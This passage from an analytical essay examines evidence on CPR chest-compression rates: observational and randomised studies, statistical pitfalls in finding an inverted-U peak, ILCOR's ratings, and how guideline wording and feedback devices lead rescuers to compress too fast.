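Cheskes and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by starting from the guideline. They compared 18,359 patients according to whether compressions met the American targets for rate, depth and compression fraction. The odds ratio for survival with good function was 1.42, almost the same as in Duval's study, but the confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 2.74. Among the 3,597 patients who regained a heartbeat only after more than ten minutes, the odds ratio was 3.03 (1.12 to 8.20). Meeting all the targets may well help in long resuscitations,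 but this result doesn't show how much rate contributed, as opposed to depth or fewer pauses.

### Large studies with no clear relationship

*The impact of increased chest compression fraction on survival* (Vaillancourt, Petersen and colleagues, 2020) analysed 12,928 patients whose initial heart rhythm a defibrillator could not treat. ILCOR reports that survival to discharge was the same at compression rates of 80 to 120 a minute as at rates outside that range (odds ratio 1.00, 0.75 to 1.32). The odds ratio for ROSC was 1.03 (0.93 to 1.13).

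A comparison that groups slow and fast compressions together can still test for an inverted U, because both should have worse outcomes than the middle group. The middle group did not do better, and the narrow interval for ROSC makes a large advantage unlikely. The survival result is less decisive because its interval reaches 1.32, which is compatible with a useful benefit, and because the middle band starts at 80 and so includes many compressions that are too slow under the guideline.

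A similar comparison by Cheskes and colleagues (2015) covered 2,011 patients who had received more than one shock. Among those without ROSC by ten minutes, the odds of achieving it later were, if anything, lower with compressions at 80 to 120 a minute than at rates outside that range (odds ratio 0.76, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.06).

Nichol, Daya and colleagues (2021), in *Compression depth measured by accelerometer vs. outcome*, estimated the effect of each additional ten compressions a minute in 5,547 patients. The odds ratio was 0.99 (0.90 to 1.08) for survival to discharge and 1.01 (0.95 to 1.06) for ROSC on arrival at the emergency department. Unlike Kilgannon's, these intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large, steady change in either direction. As with the carbon dioxide readings, though, the odds of either outcome could still rise and then fall as the rate increases, leaving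 no overall trend.

Nichol and colleagues also grouped patients by rate and depth together, comparing each group with patients who received slow compressions shallower than 3.8 cm. For compressions deeper than 5.1 cm, the estimated odds ratio for survival was 1.57 at 101 to 120 a minute and 1.23 above 120. At depths of 3.8 to 5.1 cm, the ratios were 1.40 and 1.26. For shallower compressions, the pattern reversed, with ratios of 1.18 and 1.38. The estimates for the two greater depths offer some support for an upper limit, since they suggest that good compressions lose some of their value when they are too fast. But every interval includes 1, and the one for deep, fast compressions runs from 0.58 to 2.61, so the data are also compatible with no effect of rate at any depth.

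Other studies compared the typical compression rates given to survivors and non-survivors. In the largest such comparison in ILCOR's tables, by Stiell and colleagues (2014), survivors received an average of 107.1 compressions a minute and non-survivors 108.4. With 9,136 patients, the difference was statistically significant, but about one compression a minute is too small a difference to matter in practice. Leo, Chua and colleagues (2023), in *Chest compression quality and patient outcomes*, studied 64 arrests in a Singapore hospital that used a feedback device. The median rate was 120.5 a minute in patients who regained a heartbeat and 121.9 in those who did not. This does not reproduce Kilgannon's hospital result, but it is only weak evidence against it, because averages and medians can match even if both very slow and very fast compressions are harmful, and only ten of Leo's patients lived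 to leave hospital.

Many of the studies for and against a peak drew on the same source, so counting them on each side would be misleading. Idris, Duval, Awad, Vaillancourt and Nichol all used data from the Resuscitation Outcomes Consortium, a North American research network, and several of their study periods overlap. Much of their disagreement probably comes from differences in the patients, rate bands, outcomes and statistical models they chose. The statistical model also mattered in the group's later study, Idris and colleagues (2015), which found lower survival at 120 to 139 compressions a minute only after adjusting for depth and compression fraction.

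### Where the peak falls

Some studies put the best rate below the middle of the guideline's range. *Quantifying the effect of cardiopulmonary resuscitation quality on cardiac arrest outcome*, a meta-analysis, pooled six studies and measured how far each patient's compression rate was from a target. This method can detect a peak in survival at a middle rate, which a comparison of average rates would miss. Compared with non-survivors' rates, survivors' rates were about five compressions a minute closer to 100 and about five closer to 85.

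In *Compliance with CPR quality guidelines and survival after 30 days*, Järvenpää, Mäki and colleagues (2023) studied 181 adults in Finland who had cardiac arrests outside hospital. Compared with compression rates below 100 a minute, the odds ratio for surviving 30 days was 7.92 (2.11 to 29.82) at 100 to 110 and 2.74 (0.42 to 17.8) at 110 to 120. The estimate is higher for 100 to 110, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the study can't really distinguish the two bands. The published comparison has no band above 120. Survivors and non-survivors also had nearly identical median rates, at 113 and 112 a minute.

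The children's data do not fit the guideline's range of 100 to 120 compressions a minute. In *Chest compression rates and pediatric in-hospital cardiac arrest survival outcomes*, Sutton, Reeder and colleagues (2018) studied 164 intensive care patients, from full-term babies to teenagers. Survival to discharge was 1.92 times as likely at 80 to 99 compressions a minute as at 100 to 120, with a confidence interval of 1.13 to 3.29. This figure is a risk ratio, which compares percentages directly and so avoids the exaggeration of odds ratios. The risk ratios were also above 1 at 121 to 140 (1.15) and above 140 (1.31), but neither was statistically significant. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that survival was lowest in the recommended range and higher on either side.

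The apparent advantage of 80 to 99 compressions a minute is uncertain because the study was small. Blood pressure was not clearly better at those rates, so there is no obvious physiological reason for the advantage, and the result is the opposite of what Babbs's model predicts for small bodies. In a separate study of 390 children who had cardiac arrests outside hospital, which ILCOR also lists, survival at 100 to 120 a minute was not clearly different from survival at other rates (odds ratio 1.14, with an interval of 0.51 to 2.53). Together, the two studies do not reliably show the rate at which survival peaks in children.

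| Study | Patients | Rates compared, per minute | Outcome | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idris and colleagues | 3,098 adults, outside hospital | Continuous curve | ROSC | Peak near 125 |
| Idris and colleagues | Same patients | Over 140 against 80–140 | Survival to discharge | 0.61 (0.29–1.25) |
| Kilgannon and colleagues | 222 adults, in hospital | 121–140 against 100–120 | ROSC | 4.48 (1.42–14.14) |
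| Kilgannon and colleagues | Same patients | 121–140 against 100–120 | Survival with good function | 2.67 (0.30–24.21) |
| Duval and colleagues | 3,643 adults, outside hospital | Within 20% of 107 and 4.7 cm, against the rest | Survival with good function | 1.44 (1.07–1.94) |
| Awad and colleagues | 22,416 adults, outside hospital | 100–120 against 50–99 | Survival with good function | 1.59 (1.31–1.95) |
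| Awad and colleagues | Same patients | Over 120 against 50–99 | Survival with good function | 0.97 (0.65–1.44) |
| Vaillancourt and colleagues | 12,928 adults, outside hospital | 80–120 against the rest | Survival to discharge | 1.00 (0.75–1.32) |
| Nichol and colleagues | 5,547 adults, outside hospital | Each extra 10 | Survival to discharge | 0.99 (0.90–1.08) |
| Järvenpää and colleagues | 181 adults, outside hospital | 100–110 against under 100 | Survival to 30 days | 7.92 (2.11–29.82) |
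| Sutton and colleagues | 164 children, in hospital | 80–99 against 100–120 | Survival to discharge | 1.92 (1.13–3.29), risk ratio |

In adults, the apparent best rate depends on the outcome measured. In the two studies with a visible peak in ROSC, the peak was at about 125 compressions a minute, just above the guideline's limit. For survival with good function, Duval's best rate was 107, and Awad's best band was 100 to 120. If ROSC is a proxy and survival with good function is the true objective, choosing the rate that maximises ROSC would make compressions about 18 a minute too fast by Duval's estimate.

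This gap may have a medical cause, since the rate that gives the heart its best chance of restarting need not be the best one for the brain. It could also be a statistical accident, because the ROSC peaks and the survival peaks come from different analyses with different patients. The fairest test is to compare both outcomes in the same people. Kilgannon's patients did not show the expected shift. The estimates for good function also favoured 121 to 140 compressions a minute over 100 to 120, but the interval from 0.30 to 24.21 is compatible with both severe harm and enormous benefit. Idris and colleagues had far more patients and found a peak for ROSC but none for survival. Survival may not depend much on rate, or their study may have had too few survivors, about 270, to show a peak.

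## Whether fast compressions cause the worse outcomes

Even where patients who received fast compressions did worse, speed may not be the cause. A CPR instructor can still teach people to stay below 120 a minute, because doing so probably does little harm. The doubt matters more when the curve is used as a model for something else, because predicting what happens when a setting is increased requires assuming that the setting itself causes the decline.

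### One study with two answers

Idris, Guffey and colleagues (2015), in *Chest Compression Rates and Survival Following Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, provided some of the main evidence for the upper limit. They used defibrillator recordings of the first five minutes of CPR by ambulance crews, collected during a clinical trial of other aspects of resuscitation. They sorted the patients into five bands by compression rate and ran two statistical models. The first covered 10,371 patients. The second also adjusted for compression depth and compression fraction, but covered only the 6,399 patients with depth data. ILCOR's *Data Tables* list the results of both models, with 100 to 119 compressions a minute as the reference.

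| Rate per minute | Survival, without depth and fraction | Survival, adjusted for depth and fraction | ROSC, adjusted for depth and fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 1.31 (0.86–2.00) | 0.89 (0.53–1.50) | 0.97 (0.74–1.27) |
| 80–99 | 0.87 (0.71–1.06) | 0.73 (0.57–0.93) | 0.99 (0.86–1.13) |
| 100–119 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 120–139 | 0.89 (0.72–1.09) | 0.63 (0.45–0.88) | 0.98 (0.82–1.16) |
| 140 and above | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) | 0.95 (0.53–1.70) | 1.08 (0.79–1.47) |

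In the simpler model, survival in no band differs significantly from survival in the reference band of 100 to 119 compressions a minute. In the fuller model, survival is significantly lower in the bands just below and just above it. If a patient has a 10% chance of survival in the reference band, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower it to about 6.5% (interval 4.8% to 8.9%), or three to four fewer survivors per hundred patients.

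However, the fuller model's estimates from the slowest band to the fastest are 0.89, 0.73, 1, 0.63 and 0.95, which don't form a smooth hump. No account of blood flow predicts that 150 compressions a minute is nearly as good as 110 while 130 is much worse. The intervals for the slowest and fastest bands are wide enough to be consistent with an inverted U, so these estimates fail to confirm the limit without refuting it.

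Both significant results also depend on the same reference group. If the patients at 100 to 119 happened to do well by luck, the bands on either side would both look worse. The two models, applied to survival and ROSC, also produced 16 comparisons. A common correction for running many tests divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The two significant p-values, 0.007 and 0.011, meet the corrected threshold if we count only the four survival comparisons in the fuller model (0.0125), but not if we count all 16 (0.003). The 0.003 threshold is probably too strict, because the comparisons overlap.

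The results for ROSC are harder to reconcile with the idea that fast compressions cause harm. If fast compressions deprived the heart muscle of blood, fewer hearts should restart, but all eight odds ratios across both models lie between 0.97 and 1.10. Speed could lower survival without lowering ROSC if the damage showed up later, perhaps because the brain received too little blood during CPR. However, in the animal experiment that Hwang and colleagues cite, blood flow to the brain was no different at 150 compressions a minute than at 100.

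### Confounding and mediation

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the compression rate and the outcome. For example, an inexperienced crew in a cramped stairwell might compress too fast because they are nervous, and also be slow to deliver a shock. If more of their patients die because of the late shock, a comparison of compression rates will make it look as if the fast compressions caused those deaths.

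Smith and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues (2020) in which 25.5% of patients survived with good brain function when a bystander had used the correct hand position and compressed at least 5 cm deep and at least 100 times a minute. Among other patients who received bystander CPR, 5.7% did. Good compressions may well save lives, but a more than fourfold difference probably also reflects who gives them. A trained bystander might also start sooner or call for help more quickly.

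Researchers can adjust for the factors they have recorded, such as age, but not for nervousness. The 2015 study has the advantage of using compression rates from the first five minutes, so later events in the resuscitation could not have influenced them.

Mediation is different, because the extra factor lies on the path from cause to effect. If a rescuer speeds up, pushes less deeply as a result, and the patient dies from the shallow compressions, then speed caused the death, with depth as the mediator. Researchers should not adjust for depth if they want to predict what happens when real rescuers speed up, since depth may change too. They need to compare patients whose compressions were equally deep only if they want to know whether speed does harm by itself.

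If fast compressions do harm mainly by being shallow, adjusting for depth should move the odds ratio towards 1. For 120 to 139 compressions a minute, the ratio instead moved away from 1, from 0.89 to 0.63. At face value, speed has a harmful effect of its own, which the simpler model hides because fast crews have some other advantage. Perhaps energetic crews both press faster and pause less. In the trial by Hwang and colleagues, however, the faster group had a slightly lower compression fraction (94.3% against 95.9%), so speed itself doesn't seem to reduce pauses.

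The two models are hard to compare because the fuller one leaves out 3,972 of the patients. If the change in the result came entirely from leaving them out, and not from the extra adjustment, a rough calculation from the published intervals puts their odds ratio at about 1.1 at 120 to 139 compressions a minute, against 0.63 for the patients with depth data. That would be a surprisingly large gap for chance alone. But whether depth was recorded may have depended on the equipment a crew carried, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. Running both models on the same 6,399 patients would separate the effect of the adjustment from the effect of the sample, but ILCOR lists no such result.

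Adjusting for depth can also introduce error. Depth depends partly on the rate and partly on how soft the patient's chest is. Since fast compressions tend to be shallower, a patient who received fast and deep compressions is more likely than average to have had a soft chest. If soft chests were more common among frail patients, the model would in effect compare fast compressions on frail people with slower ones on sturdier people, and speed would look deadlier than it is. There is no evidence that this happened in the 2015 study, but the possibility means that the figure with more adjustments, 0.63, isn't necessarily closer to the truth than 0.89.

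### The Korean randomised trial

Random assignment deals with confounding because a nervous crew or a frail patient is equally likely to end up in either group. Hwang and colleagues ran their trial in the emergency departments of 12 Korean university hospitals between November 2011 and December 2012. When a patient arrived in cardiac arrest, the physician in charge opened a sealed envelope that assigned either 100 or 120 compressions a minute, and the team set a metronome to that rate. A feedback display kept depth at about 5.6 cm in both groups, which largely prevented faster compressions from doing harm by being shallower. The researchers randomised 470 patients and analysed 292.

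| Outcome | 100 a minute (136 patients) | 120 a minute (156 patients) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSC for over 20 minutes | 50.7% | 42.9% | 7.8 (−3.7 to 19.2) |
| Survival to discharge | 16.9% | 12.8% | 4.1 (−4.1 to 12.3) |
| Survival to one month | 12.5% | 6.4% | 6.1 (−0.6 to 12.9) |
| One month with good function | 5.9% | 2.6% | 3.3 (−1.4 to 8.0) |

All four outcomes were better at 100 compressions a minute, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest was one-month survival (p = 0.073), based on only 17 survivors in one group and 10 in the other. The outcomes also overlap, since everyone who was alive after a month had also regained a heartbeat, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

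Chance differences between the groups probably don't explain the pattern. The patients assigned to 120 compressions per minute were on average three years younger, reached hospital two minutes sooner after collapsing, and more often had a cardiac cause for their arrest. None of these differences was significant, but if anything they should have helped the 120 group.

The trial is more informative about benefit than about harm. The upper end of its interval for ROSC puts 120 compressions a minute 3.7 percentage points ahead of 100. This makes a large gain from going faster unlikely, at least for patients who arrive at hospital still in cardiac arrest, although the observational peak in ROSC near 125 might have suggested a clear one.

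However, the trial was far too small to settle the matter. The researchers wanted 182 patients in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in ROSC from the usual 34% to 44%. By the standard formula, that would take about 370 in each group, and they ended the trial before reaching even 182. According to a follow-up letter in the journal, a trial would need 716 patients to detect a difference in one-month survival as large as the one observed. That figure is optimistic, because large differences found in small trials tend to be overestimates. If the true difference were half as large, the same calculation would give about 3,300 patients.

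Another weakness is that the researchers excluded patients after randomisation, removing 85 of the 221 assigned to 100 a minute and 93 of the 249 assigned to 120. These patients had pre-existing conditions, such as terminal cancer, that nobody had time to establish during the emergency. The proportions removed are almost equal (38% and 37%), which is reassuring, but randomisation does not guarantee that the two groups were still comparable once only 292 patients remained. The treating staff also knew the assigned rate, which could have influenced who was excluded, though there is no sign that it did.

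Several features of the trial probably made any real difference look smaller. Patients arrived an average of 24 minutes after collapsing, and ambulance crews had been compressing at the standard 100 a minute on the way. Ho and colleagues commented that most patients in the 120 group may have received many compressions at 100 before they reached hospital, a point Hwang and Cha (2016) address in *The Author's Response*. The recorded rates averaged 103 and 116, closer together than the assigned 100 and 120, but recordings covered only 60% of the 100 group and 72% of the 120 group.

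Hwang and colleagues concluded that 100 compressions a minute was the better rate and called for a larger trial. Both rates tested lie within the guideline's range, so the trial gives some reason to aim for the lower end of that range but does not show what happens above the upper end.

In a small Thai study described by Smith and colleagues, Riyapan and colleagues (2019) gave rescuers a device that provided feedback during CPR. The average rate fell from 140 compressions a minute, which is above the limit, to 117, while depth rose from 3.9 to 4.8 cm. Survival for 30 days with good brain function did not differ before and after the device was introduced, but with only 32 patients, the study could have missed almost any effect. Because rate and depth improved together, even a much larger study of this kind could not have shown which of them mattered.

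### How to find a peak that isn't there

Even if someone had good data on thousands of patients at every rate from 60 to 160 compressions per minute, they could find an inverted U by mistake.

Sorting patients into bands can create a false peak in survival or misplace a real drop. Even if survival had nothing to do with compression rate, one of five bands would have the highest survival by chance. With equally precise estimates, that would be one of the three middle bands 60% of the time, and a plot of the results would seem to peak in the middle. Wide bands, such as Awad's single group above 120 compressions per minute, can also make a drop that starts at 150 look as if it started at 121.

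Fitting a curve avoids the arbitrary borders but can create a peak of its own. A common choice is a quadratic, which has the form

survival = a + b × rate + c × rate²

When *c* is negative, the curve is a symmetrical arch, so it must eventually fall even if the data rise steeply and then stay flat.

Suppose six equal groups of patients receive 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160 compressions a minute, and survival is 6%, 8%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Survival levels off at 100, and faster compressions do no harm. The best-fitting quadratic still peaks at 133 a minute, with survival of 10.4%, and falls to 9.8% at 160. With enough patients, the curvature would be highly statistically significant. A researcher who took this as proof of an inverted U would warn rescuers about a decline that exists only in the fitted curve.

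In 2018 the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed a better check, called the two-lines test. It splits the data at a breakpoint and fits a straight line to each side. An algorithm chooses the breakpoint to improve the chance of detecting a real change of direction. The test supports an inverted U only if the left line rises, the right line falls, and both slopes are statistically significant. In the invented example, the right line is flat, so the test would correctly find no inverted U.

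Idris's 2012 curve and the 2015 study give very little support for a decline in outcomes at high compression rates. The significant result for the 2012 curve did not come from a separate test of the decline. The 2015 study has only two rate bands above the reference group, and in the fuller model the estimated outcome was better in the faster band.

### A strong recommendation on very weak evidence

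ILCOR's review reflects these problems. Bray, Djarv and colleagues (2026) summarise it in the committee's latest annual statement, *2026 International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation Consensus on Science With Treatment Recommendations*. For compression rate in adults, they count one randomised trial and 16 observational studies, and most of the studies of out-of-hospital arrests found no link between rate and outcome. ILCOR now considers updating its full systematic reviews a priority because enough new evidence has accumulated. For now, its 2015 recommendation stands, with the same "very low" certainty rating.

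"Very low" is the bottom of ILCOR's four levels of certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at the top level and evidence from observational studies starts at "low". Reviewers can then lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision or disagreement between studies, or raise it if, for example, the effect is large or grows with the dose. ILCOR decides separately how strongly to recommend something, considering its clinical importance and likely impact as well as the certainty of the evidence.

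ILCOR judged that the balance of effects in the new evidence favoured neither the standard compression targets nor the alternatives, and noted that studies disagreed about the best range. Part of its reasoning was that the randomised trials it found were mainly about something other than the compressions themselves, which is slightly inaccurate. That describes a trial of voice prompts in the review, but Hwang's trial was done solely to compare two compression rates. Correcting this would probably not change the rating much, given the trial's size.

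A more important limitation is that Smith and colleagues left out analyses that treated rate as continuous, unless these also compared specific ranges. The review therefore relies mostly on ranges and averages, which make it hard to locate a peak. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they can't comment on the best combination of rate and depth.

The 2026 statement also extends the target to infants and children, for whom Bray and colleagues say the rate "may be" 100 to 120 a minute. They class this as a good practice statement, which carries no certainty rating. They use the adult data as indirect evidence, although the evidence for the adult range is itself very uncertain and the data on children show no consistent pattern.

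### The case for the limit, and what is missing

The evidence for an upper limit is still better than its official rating might suggest. The two largest studies to report separately on rates above 120 are Awad's and Idris's. Awad's figures imply an odds ratio of about 0.61 for going above 120, and the fuller model in Idris's 2015 study gives 0.63 for 120 to 139. Both studies used the same research network but different patients, since Awad's had their arrests between 2011 and 2015 and Idris's between 2007 and 2009. Idris's estimate for rates above 140 is better, but pooling the study's two fast bands still gives an odds ratio of roughly 0.7.

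Fast compressions could also plausibly cause harm, because they tend to be shallower and leave less time for blood to reach the heart muscle. Aguilar and colleagues suggest that the limit introduced in 2015 was based on animal studies of such effects, together with the registry data. Some measurements in children also support this explanation. In a study of 17 children that Smith and colleagues include, end-tidal CO2 was below 15 mmHg in 92% of the periods with compressions faster than 120 a minute. But a later study of 181 children considerably weakens this support, because it found practically the same compression rate whether or not CO2 averaged above 20 mmHg.

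Perhaps the best argument for a limit of 120 compressions per minute is that rescuers have little to gain from exceeding it. No large study of adults has found significantly better survival above that rate. The main evidence for going faster is Kilgannon's result for ROSC, from 222 patients in one hospital. The Korean trial found no sign that even 120 was better than 100. The limit saves lives if faster compressions are harmful and loses almost nothing if they aren't, so a guideline can reasonably set it without proof that survival falls above 120.

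That reasoning justifies the limit but doesn't establish the curve, because it would be just as sound if survival levelled off at 110 a minute and never declined. Nobody has randomised adults to a rate above 120 and measured survival, so the claim that speed itself causes deaths there still depends on conflicting observational studies. It is also unclear where a decline would begin, how steep it would be, or whether it would persist if rescuers kept their depth constant. This evidence could support an adult curve with a solid line that rises to about 100 a minute and then stays fairly flat, but the line should be dotted beyond 120.

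A trial could test whether fast compressions cause the worse outcomes by comparing, for example, 110 with 130 compressions a minute at the same depth. The number of patients needed would depend heavily on which of Idris's two estimates was right. With 10% survival in the slower group and the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference, the trial would need about 2,000 patients if the odds ratio were 0.63 and about 27,000 if it were 0.89.

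## How a minimum target led rescuers to go too fast

Rescuers often give compressions at more than 120 a minute, perhaps partly because of how guidelines have worded the target. For decades, guideline writers worried mainly about compressions that were too slow or too few. From 2010 to 2015, the American guidelines gave a minimum rate and no maximum.

### From 60 a minute to "at least 100"

According to *Chest Compression Rate* (Nolan, Perkins and Soar, 2012), Friedrich Maass published the first description of external heart massage in 1892 and reported that patients responded better at 120 compressions a minute. However, the first description of modern CPR gave the rate as "about 60 times per minute". Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the method, and a news report from the period, Time's *Medicine*, put their rate at 60 to 80. The American Heart Association still recommended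 60 in 1980.

Animal experiments then suggested that 60 compressions a minute was too slow. In one study that Nolan and colleagues describe, 61% of dogs given 120 compressions a minute were alive after 24 hours, compared with 15% of those given 60. *The influence of manual chest compression rate on hemodynamic support* (1986), which also relied mostly on dogs, urged the association to recommend 120. Such experiments provided little information about rates above 120.

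By 2005 the American recommendation was "about 100" compressions a minute. The American Heart Association (2010) changed it to "at least 100", explaining that in most studies more compressions were associated with higher survival. This reasoning concerned the total delivered each minute, which depends on pauses as well as rate. But rescuers have to stop for breaths and shocks, so speeding up is probably an easier way to raise the total than pausing less.

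The evidence for the new minimum was thin. *Part 5* (Sayre, Koster and colleagues, 2010), the international review behind that year's guidelines, cited a hospital study that linked rates above 80 a minute with ROSC. It also cited a study of 506 patients outside hospital, in which survival improved with the compression fraction but was not associated with the rate. The review recommended at least 100 compressions a minute and set no maximum, because it found insufficient evidence for any specific upper limit.

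The American Heart Association also replaced its depth range of about 4 to 5 cm with a minimum of 5 cm. It explained that a range might confuse people and that rescuers often pushed too gently.

Europe's detailed 2010 guidelines set a range of 100 to 120 compressions a minute, but the upper limit was easy to miss. The summary of main changes in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines for Resuscitation 2010 Section 1. Executive summary* (Nolan, Soar and colleagues, 2010) gave the adult rate as "at least 100" and mentioned the limit of 120 only for children. *AHA, ERC Issue New CPR Guidelines* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2010) reported that the council's chairman, Bernd Böttiger, told the public to "push fast and firmly" at a rate of at least 100.

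The American guidelines adopted the range of 100 to 120 compressions per minute in 2015. I.M. Matters' *Updated guidelines revise recommended CPR rates, compression depth* (2015) attributes the upper limit to a large registry study that associated extremely fast compressions with inadequate depth. The limit was therefore based on the link between speed and inadequate depth, not on a demonstrated loss of life.

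### Why a minimum can push the rate up

Nobody compresses at a perfectly steady rate. Suppose a rescuer's rate varies around the intended one in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 compressions a minute. Someone who hears "about 100" will aim for 100, and someone who hears "100 to 120" will do best by aiming for 110. Someone who hears "at least 100" and aims for 100 will be too slow half the time, so a careful rescuer has to aim for about 116 to stay above the minimum roughly 95% of the time.

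| Instruction | Sensible aim | Time below 100 | Time above 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 100 to 120 | 110 | 16% | 16% |
| At least 100 | 116 | 5% | 34% |

These figures are an illustration, but they show why a minimum is attractive to someone who mainly fears slow compressions, because it nearly eliminates them. But a very cautious rescuer who wanted to stay above 100 for 99% of the time would have to aim for 123 and would spend more than half the time above 120. All of that time above 120 would be allowed under an instruction of "at least 100".

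### Students trained before and after 2010

Jones, Owen and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of the quality of basic life support provided by rescuers*, examined what happened when the European target changed. Their university in Birmingham taught CPR to first-year students of medicine, dentistry and physiotherapy, who counted as lay rescuers because they had no clinical experience. Older students ran the eight-hour course, and an assessor watched each student perform CPR on a manikin afterwards. The researchers compared the exam records of 561 students who learned the 2005 guidelines with those of 530 who learned the 2010 guidelines a year later.

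The assessors used a stopwatch. Under the 2005 guidelines, students passed if they completed 30 compressions in 15 to 22.5 seconds, or 80 to 120 a minute. Under the 2010 guidelines, the minimum rose to 100 a minute and the maximum stayed at 120, so students had 15 to 18 seconds.

Under the new guidelines, the share of students who compressed too fast rose from 2.7% (15 students) to 6.0% (32 students), a significant increase (p = 0.006). The share who compressed too slowly fell from 3.9% to 2.5% even though the minimum was much harder to meet, but chance could explain that difference. No other skill changed significantly. The overall failure rate rose from 11.1% to 16.0%.

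Jones and colleagues suggest that teachers may have stressed speed so that students would not compress at the 80 to 99 a minute that had previously been acceptable. The 2010 guidelines also asked for deeper compressions, 5 to 6 cm instead of 4 to 5, which the researchers suspect encouraged a "harder and faster" mentality. They had no recordings of the lessons, so both explanations are guesses.

If the students' compression rates followed a bell curve, the failure rates imply a rough average of 99 a minute in the first year and 111 in the second, with the standard deviation falling from about 11 to 6. The average was close to the middle of the permitted range in both years, and the second group was more consistent. With an average of exactly 110 and the same spread, about 4% of the second group would have been too fast. The average was one compression a minute higher, which accounts for the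 other 2%. If teachers did overstress speed, a slight overemphasis would have been enough to cause this difference.

Timing errors may also have inflated the increase. A student compressing at 116 a minute finishes 30 compressions in 15.5 seconds, so an assessor who stopped the watch slightly more than half a second early would fail that student for exceeding 120. More students were close to 120 in the second year, so more could have been failed this way. The records don't show how far above 120 anyone went, and the students were not randomly assigned to a guideline.

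More importantly, both groups had a maximum of 120, and assessors failed students who exceeded it. The study shows that raising a minimum can lead people to exceed an unchanged maximum. It doesn't test the American wording, which had no maximum.

### Rescuers overshoot under other wordings too

Some rescuers were already exceeding the recommended rate before any guideline used the words "at least". The ambulance crews in Idris's first study averaged 112 compressions a minute when the recommendation was about 100. *Basic life support and automated external defibrillator skills among ambulance personnel* reports a test of 20 ambulance workers against the 2005 guidelines, in which they averaged 123 a minute on a manikin and half exceeded 120.

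A target range with a maximum doesn't reliably stop rescuers from going too fast either. *CPR with restricted patient access using alternative rescuer positions*, a manikin study that simulated the aftermath of an avalanche, used the target of 100 to 120 compressions a minute. The average rate was about 125, and 34% of the CPR cycles were within the range. Another 5% were too slow, which leaves about 61% that were too fast.

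These results are hard to reconcile with the view of Clifton Callaway, who chaired the American Heart Association's emergency care committee. In the association's *New resuscitation guidelines update CPR chest pushes* (2018), he called it "pretty difficult" to exceed 120 compressions a minute and said that most people naturally compress at 100 to 110. That may be true of some groups. Wójcik, Kłosiewicz and Puślecki (2026), in *Basic Life Support Knowledge and Simulated Chest Compression Performance*, tested 152 staff of Polish primary care practices on a manikin, and the average rates for doctors, nurses and administrators were between 103 and 107. But individuals varied so much that only 30% of compressions were at 100 to 120 a minute. Only half of the staff who took the accompanying written test knew the recommended rate, so the wording of the guideline can hardly have affected how fast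 many of them compressed.

### Devices that prompt rescuers

A defibrillator with a motion sensor can measure each compression and respond immediately, so the target is much harder to ignore. *The effect of audiovisual feedback of monitor/defibrillators on percentage of appropriate compression* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied such a device in intensive care units at a hospital in Seoul. A metronome beeped when the rate fell below 100 a minute. When the rate rose above 120, the screen showed it against a yellow background, but there was no sound. For depth, the device could play "push harder" or "good compression", but it had no voice prompt for pushing too hard.

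The researchers compared 30 cardiac arrests with feedback and 30 without, using about 55,000 compressions from the first ten minutes of each.

| Share of compressions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 a minute | 8.6% | 11.9% |
| 100 to 120 a minute | 75.5% | 67.3% |
| Above 120 a minute | 15.9% | 20.8% |
| Shallower than 5 cm | 26.5% | 18.9% |
| 5 to 6 cm | 22.1% | 16.9% |
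| Deeper than 6 cm | 51.4% | 64.2% |

The researchers suggest that rescuers sped up when they heard the metronome and then, with no sound to slow them down, stayed too fast. That could explain why fast compressions rose from 15.9% to 20.8%. It doesn't explain why the rate became more erratic, with slow compressions also more common and the average still at 112 a minute. If a one-sided prompt had simply made everyone go faster, slow compressions should have become less common and the average should have risen.

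Depth fits the idea of a one-sided target much better. With feedback, fewer compressions were too shallow, more were too deep, and the average depth rose from 6.1 to 6.7 cm. Most compressions were already too deep without feedback, but the only corrective prompt was to push deeper, and the whole distribution shifted that way.

Even this pattern could be a coincidence. In their tests, the researchers treated every compression as a separate piece of evidence, but the compressions came from only 60 patients. When they compared averages per patient over the whole resuscitation, neither rate (p = 0.40) nor depth (p = 0.11) differed significantly. The two sets of patients also came from different periods, and more than 70% of the resuscitations in these units were missing from the data, mainly because there was no sensor file. The prompts were in English, which was not the staff's first language,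 and the researchers think the voice may have sounded like an alarm and made people press harder and faster.

A German study found the opposite for rate. *Real-time feedback improves chest compression quality in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Lakomek, Lukas and colleagues, 2020) followed 292 resuscitations by ambulance crews in the district of Osnabrück. The first group of crews had no sensor and averaged 127.8 compressions a minute. The second used a sensor that recorded silently, and averaged 123.0. The third received spoken and visual prompts whenever they departed from the guidelines, and averaged 119.2. The share of compressions at 100 to 120 a minute rose from 30% in the first group to 36% in the second and 45% in the third.

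More than half of the drop in the average rate came before the device gave any prompts. Lakomek and colleagues attribute this to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being observed, but acknowledge that crews may also have improved during the study. The average fell by about four more compressions a minute once the prompts began, which suggests that prompts can slow people down when they warn against going too fast as well as too slow.

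The contrast with Seoul is suggestive, but the lack of an audible upper limit wasn't the only difference. The German crews started well above 120 and had an obvious error to correct, whereas the Korean teams already averaged 112. The devices and settings also differed. A fair test would compare the same device with and without a warning above 120.

Rescuers can hold a steady rate if they have a beat to follow. In the trial by Hwang and colleagues, when the metronome was set to 100 beats a minute, the middle half of patients received between 100 and 104 compressions a minute. A metronome that beeps continuously gives rescuers a rate to match, while one that starts only when the rate falls below 100 is mostly a signal to speed up.

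### How close this comes to optimising a metric

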